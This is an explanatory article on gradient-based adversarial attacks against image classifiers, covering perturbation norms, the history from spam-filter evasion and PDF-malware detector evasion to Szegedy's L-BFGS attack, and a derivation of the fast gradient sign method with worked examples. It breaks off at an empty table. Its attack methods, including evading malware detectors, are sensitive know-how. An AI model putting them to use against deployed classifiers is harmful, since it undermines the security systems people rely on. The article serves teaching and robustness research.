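# Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers: from the first adversarial examples to the fast gradient sign method

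## Image classifiers, input gradients and the size of a perturbation

A gradient-based attack on an image classifier computes a small change to a picture that makes the classifier likely to label it wrongly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the pixel-by-pixel change is called the perturbation, usually written δ. The two pictures may look the same to a person. Such attacks are possible because a neural network is a differentiable function, so anyone who has its weights can calculate how its error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the best-known attack of this kind, needs that calculation only once. Comparing perturbation sizes between papers requires care over units, because papers report them on scales that differ by a factor of 255.

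### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey picture h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector of h × w intensities, each between 0 (no intensity) and 1 (full intensity). A colour picture becomes a vector of 3 × h × w numbers on the same scale, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In the literature, "changing a pixel" in a colour image often means changing one of these three values.

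The classifier is then a function from this vector, x, to one probability per class. In a neural network the function is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one number for each class, the logit, which may be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

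p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities p_i each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. If a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the label is "cat".

Training and attacks both need a single number for how wrong that output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write as

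J(x, y) = −log p(y|x)

where y is the correct class and p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.41 if the picture really shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a truck. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

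An attacker wants to change the predicted label, but the label changes abruptly and so provides no useful gradient. Attacks can instead increase the loss, which changes smoothly, although a higher loss does not always change the label. The label must be right as long as the correct class has more than half of the probability (a loss below about 0.69), and with a thousand classes the correct one may still rank first with a much smaller share. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably without changing the label. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, list losses based on the difference between logits as common alternatives. The sign of the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes shows directly whether the label is right.

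### Two gradients from one backward pass

The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) compare training a classifier with attacking it. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the loss J small while the images stay fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x by a perturbation δ to make the loss at x + δ large. Both can follow a gradient, which is a list of derivatives. Training uses the derivatives of J with respect to the weights, while the attack uses the derivatives with respect to the pixel values, called the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased.

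A classifier with a single layer is enough to show how closely the two are related. Let the logit of class i be the sum over pixels of w_ij x_j, plus a constant. For cross-entropy after softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit i is p_i for a wrong class and p_i − 1 for the correct one. Call this the error term e_i. In the example above, with "cat" correct, the error terms are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The chain rule then gives

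∂J/∂w_ij = e_i x_j  and  ∂J/∂x_j = Σ_i e_i w_ij

The attack uses the same error terms as training, but multiplies them by the weights instead of the pixels. Suppose one pixel's weights for the three classes are 0.5, −1 and 2. Its entry in the input gradient is about −0.23, so darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0023. That effect is tiny, but the image has many other pixels, and their effects can add up.

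In a deep network the same thing happens layer by layer. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the loss. At each layer it combines the error terms from above with the layer's stored inputs to get the weight gradient, and with the layer's weights to get the error terms for the layer below. The last error terms, those for the pixels, are the input gradient, which ordinary training doesn't use. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the same backward pass can compute both gradients.

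This is also why the input gradient takes little computation. A backward pass gives the derivatives for all the pixel values together. A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, so changing each one slightly in turn and running the network again would take 3,072 extra runs. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a full gradient with the backward method takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. When they timed a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, while changing each variable in turn took 28.63 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

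One forward and backward pass gives the gradients with respect to both the weights and the image, but only at their current values. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training algorithm that uses the same pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. An attacker who has already altered the image must run another pass to find the next step, because the gradient is different at the new point. Comparisons of attacks therefore often count passes.

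### How large is a change?

An attack that could repaint the whole picture would be of no interest, so every formulation needs a measure of the size of δ. The usual measures are norms. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: square every entry, add the squares, take the root. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Take an image of four pixels on the 0–1 scale and the perturbation

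δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.02)

Its L∞ norm is 0.02. Its L2 norm is √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0004) = 0.03, and its L1 norm is 0.05.

The three norms are close together for four pixels but can differ widely for a real image, so the choice of norm decides which changes count as small. In a grey picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. Flipping one pixel from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged gives a value of 1 for all three norms. The single-pixel change is ten times as large as the other by the L∞ norm, but only about a third as large by the L2 norm.

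Most work on FGSM limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation to ε, called the perturbation budget. Each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so the permitted images form a box around the original. Under an L2 or L1 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

None of these norms measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, leaving the search for a better measure to later work. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks unchanged but may be far from the original in every norm above. Mądry and colleagues mention small rotations and translations as perturbations that norm limits fail to capture. The norms remain in use largely because they are easy to compute and optimise over, and because using the same norms makes it possible to compare results across papers.

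### Units and the edge of the scale

Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some papers state ε on that scale, and others first divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A reader who confuses the two scales will misread ε by a factor of 255.

| ε on the 0–255 scale | ε on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0078 |
| 8 | 0.0314 |
| 16 | 0.0627 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 |
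| 76.5 | 0.3 |

A budget of "8/255", which Cinà and colleagues give as an example of a preset budget, is 8 steps on the integer scale, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. A single paper can use both scales. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) say they will always state ε on the 0–255 scale, but then report one experiment on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. That is almost a third of the distance from black to white, but a reader who assumed the 0–255 scale would take it to be less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

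Converting between norms is riskier than converting between scales. Shafahi and colleagues describe an L2 radius of 3 on the 0–1 scale as roughly equivalent, for ImageNet pictures, to an L∞ budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. The arithmetic holds for a change spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size. Such a picture has 150,528 values, and moving each by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of about 3.04. But the L2 limit also allows a few pixels to change completely, which the L∞ limit does not.

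The second constraint, which applies whatever the norm, is that no value in the altered image may be below 0 or above the maximum. Attack code enforces this by clipping, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8 on the integer scale, a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255.

### The test images

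Most of the experiments use one of three sets of labelled images. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels, so it can be treated as a vector of 784 numbers, and the test set has 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

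ImageNet is far larger, with over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In papers on attacks, however, "ImageNet" nearly always means the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition from 2010. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the split for the 2012 edition as 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers held back. Researchers therefore commonly report results on the validation images.

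Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct class. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five the model rates most probable. The difference matters under attack because some of the thousand classes are similar. An attack that makes the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another lowers top-1 accuracy but may leave top-5 accuracy unchanged, so a figure for accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

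### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker asks for

Computing an input gradient by backpropagation requires the network's weights. An attack with access to them is called a white-box attack, and Carlini and Wagner assume this access throughout. A black-box attack does not use the weights or gradients of the model under attack, but the term covers different situations. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) applies it to attackers who can see only the model's outputs, whereas Kurakin and colleagues, in their paper on the physical world, apply it to attacks made without any access to the model. An attacker who can submit pictures and see exact probabilities could estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly, but would need thousands of submissions. An attacker with no access has to develop the attack on another model and hope that it also works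 on the target.

There are also two ways to pose the attacker's problem. The minimum-change form asks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

The fixed-budget form sets the size in advance and asks for as much damage as possible within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Both kinds of attack must keep x + δ within the valid range of pixel values. The 2013 attack at the start of the next section is a minimum-change attack, and FGSM is a fixed-budget attack.

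A minimum-change attack gives a distance for each image, and the model's accuracy at any budget can be calculated from those distances. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses this advantage. Suppose that for five test images the smallest successful changes found, in L∞ norm on the 0–255 scale, are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, where 0 means that the model already misclassified the clean image. At a budget of 2, two of the five are misclassified, so robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly under the attack) is 60%. At a budget of 8 it is 20%. A fixed-budget attack run at ε = 8 would give only the second figure, and getting the first would require another run at ε = 2. However, a fixed-budget attack can take much less computation, because it doesn't need to search for the point at which the label first changes.

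Either way, the figure depends on the attack as well as the model. If a minimum-change attack finds a distance of 6, a better one might find 4, and if a fixed-budget attack fails on an image, a misclassified version may still exist within the budget. Carlini and Wagner note that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

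## The discovery: finding the smallest misleading change by optimisation

Researchers first studied attacks of this kind on spam filters. Naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier of the early 2000s, scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and rejects a message if its total score is above a threshold. Spammers learnt to get under the threshold by adding words common in legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) expressed this as an optimisation problem. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer looks for the message with the lowest total cost that the filter accepts, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage". Replacing words with pixels and the cost with a norm gives the minimum-change form of the attacker's problem.

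Because the scores are added together, the spammer needs no gradient. If all words are equally easy to add, the best plan is to add the most innocent ones first. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, allowing up to 20 added words per message. The filter missed 94 messages before the additions and all 481 after them. A second filter, designed on the assumption that the spammer would follow this plan, missed only 93.

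Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knew every score in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and gave their attacker only a test account for checking which messages the filter blocked. In more than half of the runs that got started, the attack found a disguise that required at most 17% more change than the smallest possible one. But against naive Bayes it needed a median of about 25,000 messages when the attacker tried 1,000 common words, and about 261,000 with a dictionary of 23,000 words.

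### Gradient descent against non-linear classifiers

These attacks worked on linear classifiers, in which a word has the same effect on the score whatever else the message contains. Some researchers expected non-linear classifiers to be much safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, quotes a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. The study's most aggressive attack on a non-linear classifier succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this non-linear one.

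An attacker can deal with the non-linearity by computing the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the direction of fastest change at the current input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used it against neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers that can be linear or non-linear. Their classifiers had two classes and a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attack solves

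minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the largest change allowed. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of g, scales it to length 1, and moves a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If the new point is too far from x₀, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when the score has almost ceased to fall. This is a fixed-budget attack, and it pushes the score as low as it can. A sample that only just crossed the boundary would be easy to catch, since the defender could move the threshold slightly.

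Gradient descent can also lead into regions with no training data, where g may be flat and its value tells the attacker little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the whole term, which they called the mimicry component.

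They demonstrated the attack on a handwritten 3 from MNIST, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The changes could total up to 5,000 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 6.4 per pixel on average. Without mimicry, the altered image barely resembled a 7, but the SVM classified it as one. With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of the two digits, so the change was easy to see.

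A more substantial test used PDF malware, with a corpus of 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files. The classifiers used counts of the keywords in each file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing objects can corrupt a PDF. With the threshold set so that 0.5% of legitimate files were flagged, the linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Non-linear SVMs took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed the most robust, but mainly because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction, and many more files evaded detection.

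Biggio and colleagues also tested an attack by someone who couldn't see the trained classifier. This attacker collected 100 files, used the target classifier to label them, trained a copy on those labels and attacked the copy. Files that fooled the copy fooled the original almost as often as files made with full knowledge of the original.

### What was new in December 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that tiny changes could make deep image classifiers fail, and introduced the name "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues posted it on 21 December 2013 and revised it in February 2014. Many later papers date the whole field from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call the field's main misconception. They point to the work on spam, to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and to their own 2013 attack, which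 already used gradients against neural networks and transferred from a copy to the original. Both helped develop that attack, so they have a stake in the question, but the publication dates support them. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the Szegedy paper the first on "what have come to be called 'adversarial examples'", which is fair as a statement about the name.

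Two of the findings were new. First, nearly invisible changes to photographs could fool large deep networks, whereas earlier attacks had altered word or keyword counts, or visibly smudged a digit. Second, the altered images could also fool networks that had a different architecture or were trained on entirely separate images. In the 2013 PDF experiments, the attacker's copy had always been the same type of classifier as the target.

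Biggio and Roli describe the two discoveries as parallel, with different starting points. Their group wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a detector, so it maximised the damage within a fixed limit on the change. Szegedy's group wanted to see what a network had learned, so it looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, which it expected to be visible in the object or its background. Biggio and Roli argue that their approach is the better security test, because a real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the label changes. The Szegedy paper had more influence on work with images, and was runner-up for the first test-of-time award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

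### The attack step by step

Szegedy and colleagues write r for the perturbation. Given an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f that returns a label, and a chosen wrong label l, they want to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The solution x + r is the closest valid image that the classifier labels l. Since the label itself has no useful gradient, they drop the condition on it and add a penalty for violating it:

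minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is for the target label l instead of the correct one, so the attack lowers it. The constant c > 0 sets how much a larger change counts against a lower loss. The paper uses |r| without naming a norm. Carlini and Wagner restate the problem with the squared L2 norm, as does the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The squared norm is easier to optimise because it has a gradient even at r = 0.

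A small example shows what c does. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and the attacker can only brighten one pixel, by r. The target's logit starts 2 below the other logit and gains 10 on it per unit of r, so the label changes at r = 0.2. The penalised problem is then to minimise

c·r + log(1 + exp(2 − 10r))

With c = 1, the best r is 0.42, which succeeds but changes the pixel about twice as much as necessary. With c = 4 it is 0.24, and with c = 6 it is 0.16, where the attack fails. As c rises towards 5, the solution approaches 0.2, the smallest change that works.

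The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c, which in this example would give the largest change. Carlini and Wagner say the search is for the c that gives an adversarial example of minimum distance, which is surely what Szegedy and colleagues meant. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that a later version of the attack used binary search, raising c after a success, lowering it after a failure, and halving the interval each time.

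For each value of c, an algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS searches for the best r. L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four people who developed the underlying method, BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which gives a better estimate of how far to move in each direction, but it needs a table of second derivatives for every pair of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that table would have more than 22 billion entries. BFGS estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed between earlier steps, and the limited-memory version stores only the last few steps. At each step, the algorithm uses this estimate to choose a direction, tries different distances along it, and moves. "Box-constrained" means that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

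The attack finds a small change that misleads the classifier, but a smaller one may exist because a neural network's loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). If the loss were convex, the penalty method would find the exact minimum.

The attack is targeted because its loss term requires a target label l. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could run it once for each wrong class, or 999 times on ImageNet, and keep the smallest change. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) similarly treats an untargeted attack as one with a set of target labels.

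Finding the change for even a single target takes a lot of computation. Each step of L-BFGS needs at least one forward and backward pass through the network, and the optimisation has to run again for each value of c. Trying ten values with twenty steps each would take at least 200 such passes for one image.

### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues report finding a visually similar adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network. One of the networks was AlexNet, the eight-layer ImageNet classifier published by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012. The paper shows several photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, each next to an altered copy that it labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues chose the examples at random and had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

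Szegedy et al. measured distortion as the root mean square of the change, which is its L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the average was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters, trained on unlabelled YouTube images. A car classifier built on this network's features stopped recognising cars after similarly faint changes.

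The MNIST networks needed a larger change per pixel than AlexNet. For two networks with two hidden layers each, the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero was 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 grey levels. Whether these networks were more robust than AlexNet depends on the measure. Their distortion per pixel was about nine times as large, but the total change was smaller. For a digit, 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of 1.6, whereas AlexNet's 0.0065 corresponds to about 2.5 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has far more values.

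Random noise did much less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, some sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the reason for using an optimiser is that adversarial images are so sparse around a normal image that random sampling is an inefficient way to find them.

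Even a linear softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, showed the effect. Its average minimum distortion was 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks. Very strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, raised the average minimum distortion to 0.14 for another linear classifier, but that classifier had a test error of 20%.

### How well the examples transferred

To test transfer, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one MNIST model and fed them to the others. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units labelled all its training images correctly, but it misclassified 20.3% of them when they were altered to fool a network with two layers of 200. In the opposite direction the error was 6.6%. The highest error rates came mostly from examples made for the linear classifiers with stronger weight decay, and those examples were also more distorted.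 In some other cases the examples did not transfer at all. One linear classifier had an error of 21.1% on examples made for the smaller network, compared with 21.2% on the unaltered training images.

A second experiment separated the effect of the training data from that of the architecture. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456. They altered test images to fool each network and gave them to the other two, once at the minimum distortion, about 0.06, and once with the changes amplified to 0.1.

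| Images made for | Tested on | Error at minimum distortion | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B or C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Minimum-distortion images transferred only weakly to a network trained on other data. Images made for network A gave network C an error of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size and 2.1% for clean images. When the distortion was amplified, the error rose to 43%, while noise gave 2.7%. This is probably because a minimum-change attack stops just across the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Pushing further in the same direction often crosses both, so an attacker who needs transfer should use a change larger than the minimum.

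The formula for the amplification, x + 0.1(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂, where x′ is the altered image, seems to contain a slip. With the ordinary L2 norm, the change has a total length of 0.1, which for 784 pixels is a root mean square of only 0.0036, far smaller than the original distortion. The result matches the stated 0.1 only if the norm is itself a root mean square. The text also gives the increase from 0.06 to 0.1 as 40%, but it is about 67%.

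### Bounds and pockets

To see how a tiny change at the input could grow into a large one at the output, Szegedy and colleagues computed a limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change. For layer k, the Lipschitz constant L_k is a number such that

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k ‖r‖

for every input x to the layer and every change r, where φ_k is the function that the layer computes. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix and then replaces negative numbers with zero, the largest singular value of the matrix will do as L_k, since it is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4.

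A bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. These eight multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. The bounds therefore allow a small change to grow enormously, starting as early as the first layer, but they don't show that this happens. Each bound describes a layer's worst case, and the direction that one layer stretches most may not be one that the layer before it can produce. Szegedy and colleagues say that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, though small enough ones would rule them out, and they suggest penalising the bounds during training. They also note that the analysis does not explain transfer.

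It was puzzling that a network that labels new images well should have errors right next to almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability that are nevertheless dense, much like the rational numbers. Every interval, however short, contains rational numbers, but a number drawn at random from it is almost certain not to be rational. Similarly, a test set might never contain an adversarial example even though there is one close to every test image. The comparison can't be exact, because a network's output changes continuously, so a clearly misclassified image has a small region of misclassified images around it. The failure of random noise to mislead the network fits the conjecture, but it would also fit a boundary that is close in a few directions and distant in most. Within a year, a paper co-written by two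 of the same researchers had rejected the pockets in favour of a simpler, linear explanation. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

### The first adversarial training

The same paper contains the first attempt to train a deep network on its own adversarial examples. The training set combined MNIST images with a pool of adversarial examples, part of which was continually replaced with fresh ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for networks of that size using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using carefully applied dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when training also used adversarial examples generated for the outputs of the hidden layers, and those for the higher layers seemed the most useful.

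These figures are error rates on clean digits. They suggest that adversarial examples can help a network generalise, but they do not measure whether the trained network was harder to attack. Testing the idea on a larger scale would have required a new L-BFGS search for each fresh example throughout training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, describes adversarial training as impractical at the time because these searches required so much computation.

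## The fast gradient sign method: derivation and computation

The L-BFGS attack needs hundreds of passes through the network because it searches for the smallest change that works. In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced the search with a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the input gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Nearly every pixel value therefore moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named this the fast gradient sign method.

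### Deriving the step

FGSM is an approximate answer to the fixed-budget problem, which no formula solves exactly for a deep network. But if δ is small, the loss is close to its linear approximation,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ·g

where g is the input gradient and δ·g is the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ over all pixel values. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum.

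Under an L∞ budget, the choice made for one pixel value places no limit on any other, so each product can be maximised separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product is ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

With thousands of pixel values, this sum can be large even when every term is tiny.

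The sign function comes from the choice of norm. Under an L2 budget the pixel values share one allowance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that δ·g is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is then

δ = εg/‖g‖₂

with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂. A pixel value whose gradient is ten times as large now gets ten times the change, whereas FGSM would treat the two alike. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, also give the step for an L1 budget, which spends the whole allowance on the single pixel value with the largest gradient.

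In all three cases, the predicted gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) states this rule for norms in general. The L1 norm is the dual of the L∞ norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses the same derivation for training, describing updating weights by the sign of their gradient as steepest descent under the L∞ norm.

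The derivation is only as accurate as the linear approximation. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) states that the difference between the sign step and the best possible perturbation is of order ε². If the loss is smooth and ε is small enough, halving ε should cut the error to about a quarter.

### The algorithm

The attack starts from a trained network, an image x, its correct label y and a budget ε.

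1. Run the network forwards on x.
2. Compute the loss J(x, y).
3. Run the backward pass as far as the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get g.
4. Take the sign of every entry of g.
5. Multiply the signs by ε.
6. Add the result to x.
7. Clip every value to the valid range.

A second forward pass on the altered image shows whether the attack worked. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch library, implements steps 4 to 7 in three lines of code.

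The sign step remains optimal for the linear problem after clipping, because each pixel value still has its own separate range. This is no longer true under an L2 budget, because clipping one pixel value frees some of the budget for others, and a simple clipped step leaves it unused.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents widely used attack code, leaves the sign out of the formula and gives the update as x plus ε times the gradient. Taken literally, this is a different attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the fast gradient value method. Its ε does not limit the size of the change, which also depends on the size of the gradient.

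### A four-pixel example

An attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, can be computed by hand. For an image x, the classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so it predicts class 1 when the score is positive. Suppose b = 0, the image has four pixels on the 0–1 scale, and the correct class is 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is then (p − 1)w.

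| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Input gradient | −0.71 | 0.35 | −1.06 | 0.71 |
| Change at ε = 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| New value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.646. After the attack, the score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.2, the probability is 0.450, and the model misclassifies the input. The score has fallen by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Any ε above 0.6/8 = 0.075 would have been enough to cause the error.

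For this model, the sign step increases the loss as much as the budget allows. The loss depends on the image only through the score and rises whenever the score falls, so the attacker only has to minimize the score, which is a linear function of the image. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) gives the solution as −εy·sign(w), where the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1.

The predicted rise in the loss is still only approximate, because the loss is a curved function of the score. The formula ε‖g‖₁ predicts a rise of 0.283, but the actual rise is 0.361. Halving ε to 0.05 gives a predicted rise of 0.142 and an actual rise of 0.161. The error falls from 0.077 to 0.019, about a quarter of its previous value, which is consistent with the lemma.

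The perturbation in the table has an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4. With each of those as the budget, the best steps are:

| Budget | Best change to the four pixels | New score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm of 0.1 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.20 |
| L2 norm of 0.2 | −0.094, +0.047, −0.141, +0.094 | −0.25 |
| L1 norm of 0.4 | 0, 0, −0.4, 0 | −0.60 |

The L2 step and the sign step are each the best one for their own norm. The L2 step lowers the score further, but it changes the third pixel by 0.141, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.1. If the attacker shrinks the step to fit that budget, the score falls to exactly 0 and the classifier is undecided.

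Huang and colleagues found the same result on a convolutional MNIST network. When they compared perturbations of equal L2 norm, from 0 to 4, the L2 step reduced accuracy much more than the sign step. This is weak evidence against FGSM, because measuring size by the L2 norm favors the L2 step.

### What the speed costs

The fast gradient sign method replaces the L-BFGS search with one forward and one backward pass. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed both attacks on a laptop without using a graphics processor. They also measured the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's L2 norm.

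| Network | FGSM time per image | L-BFGS time per image | FGSM relative size | L-BFGS relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
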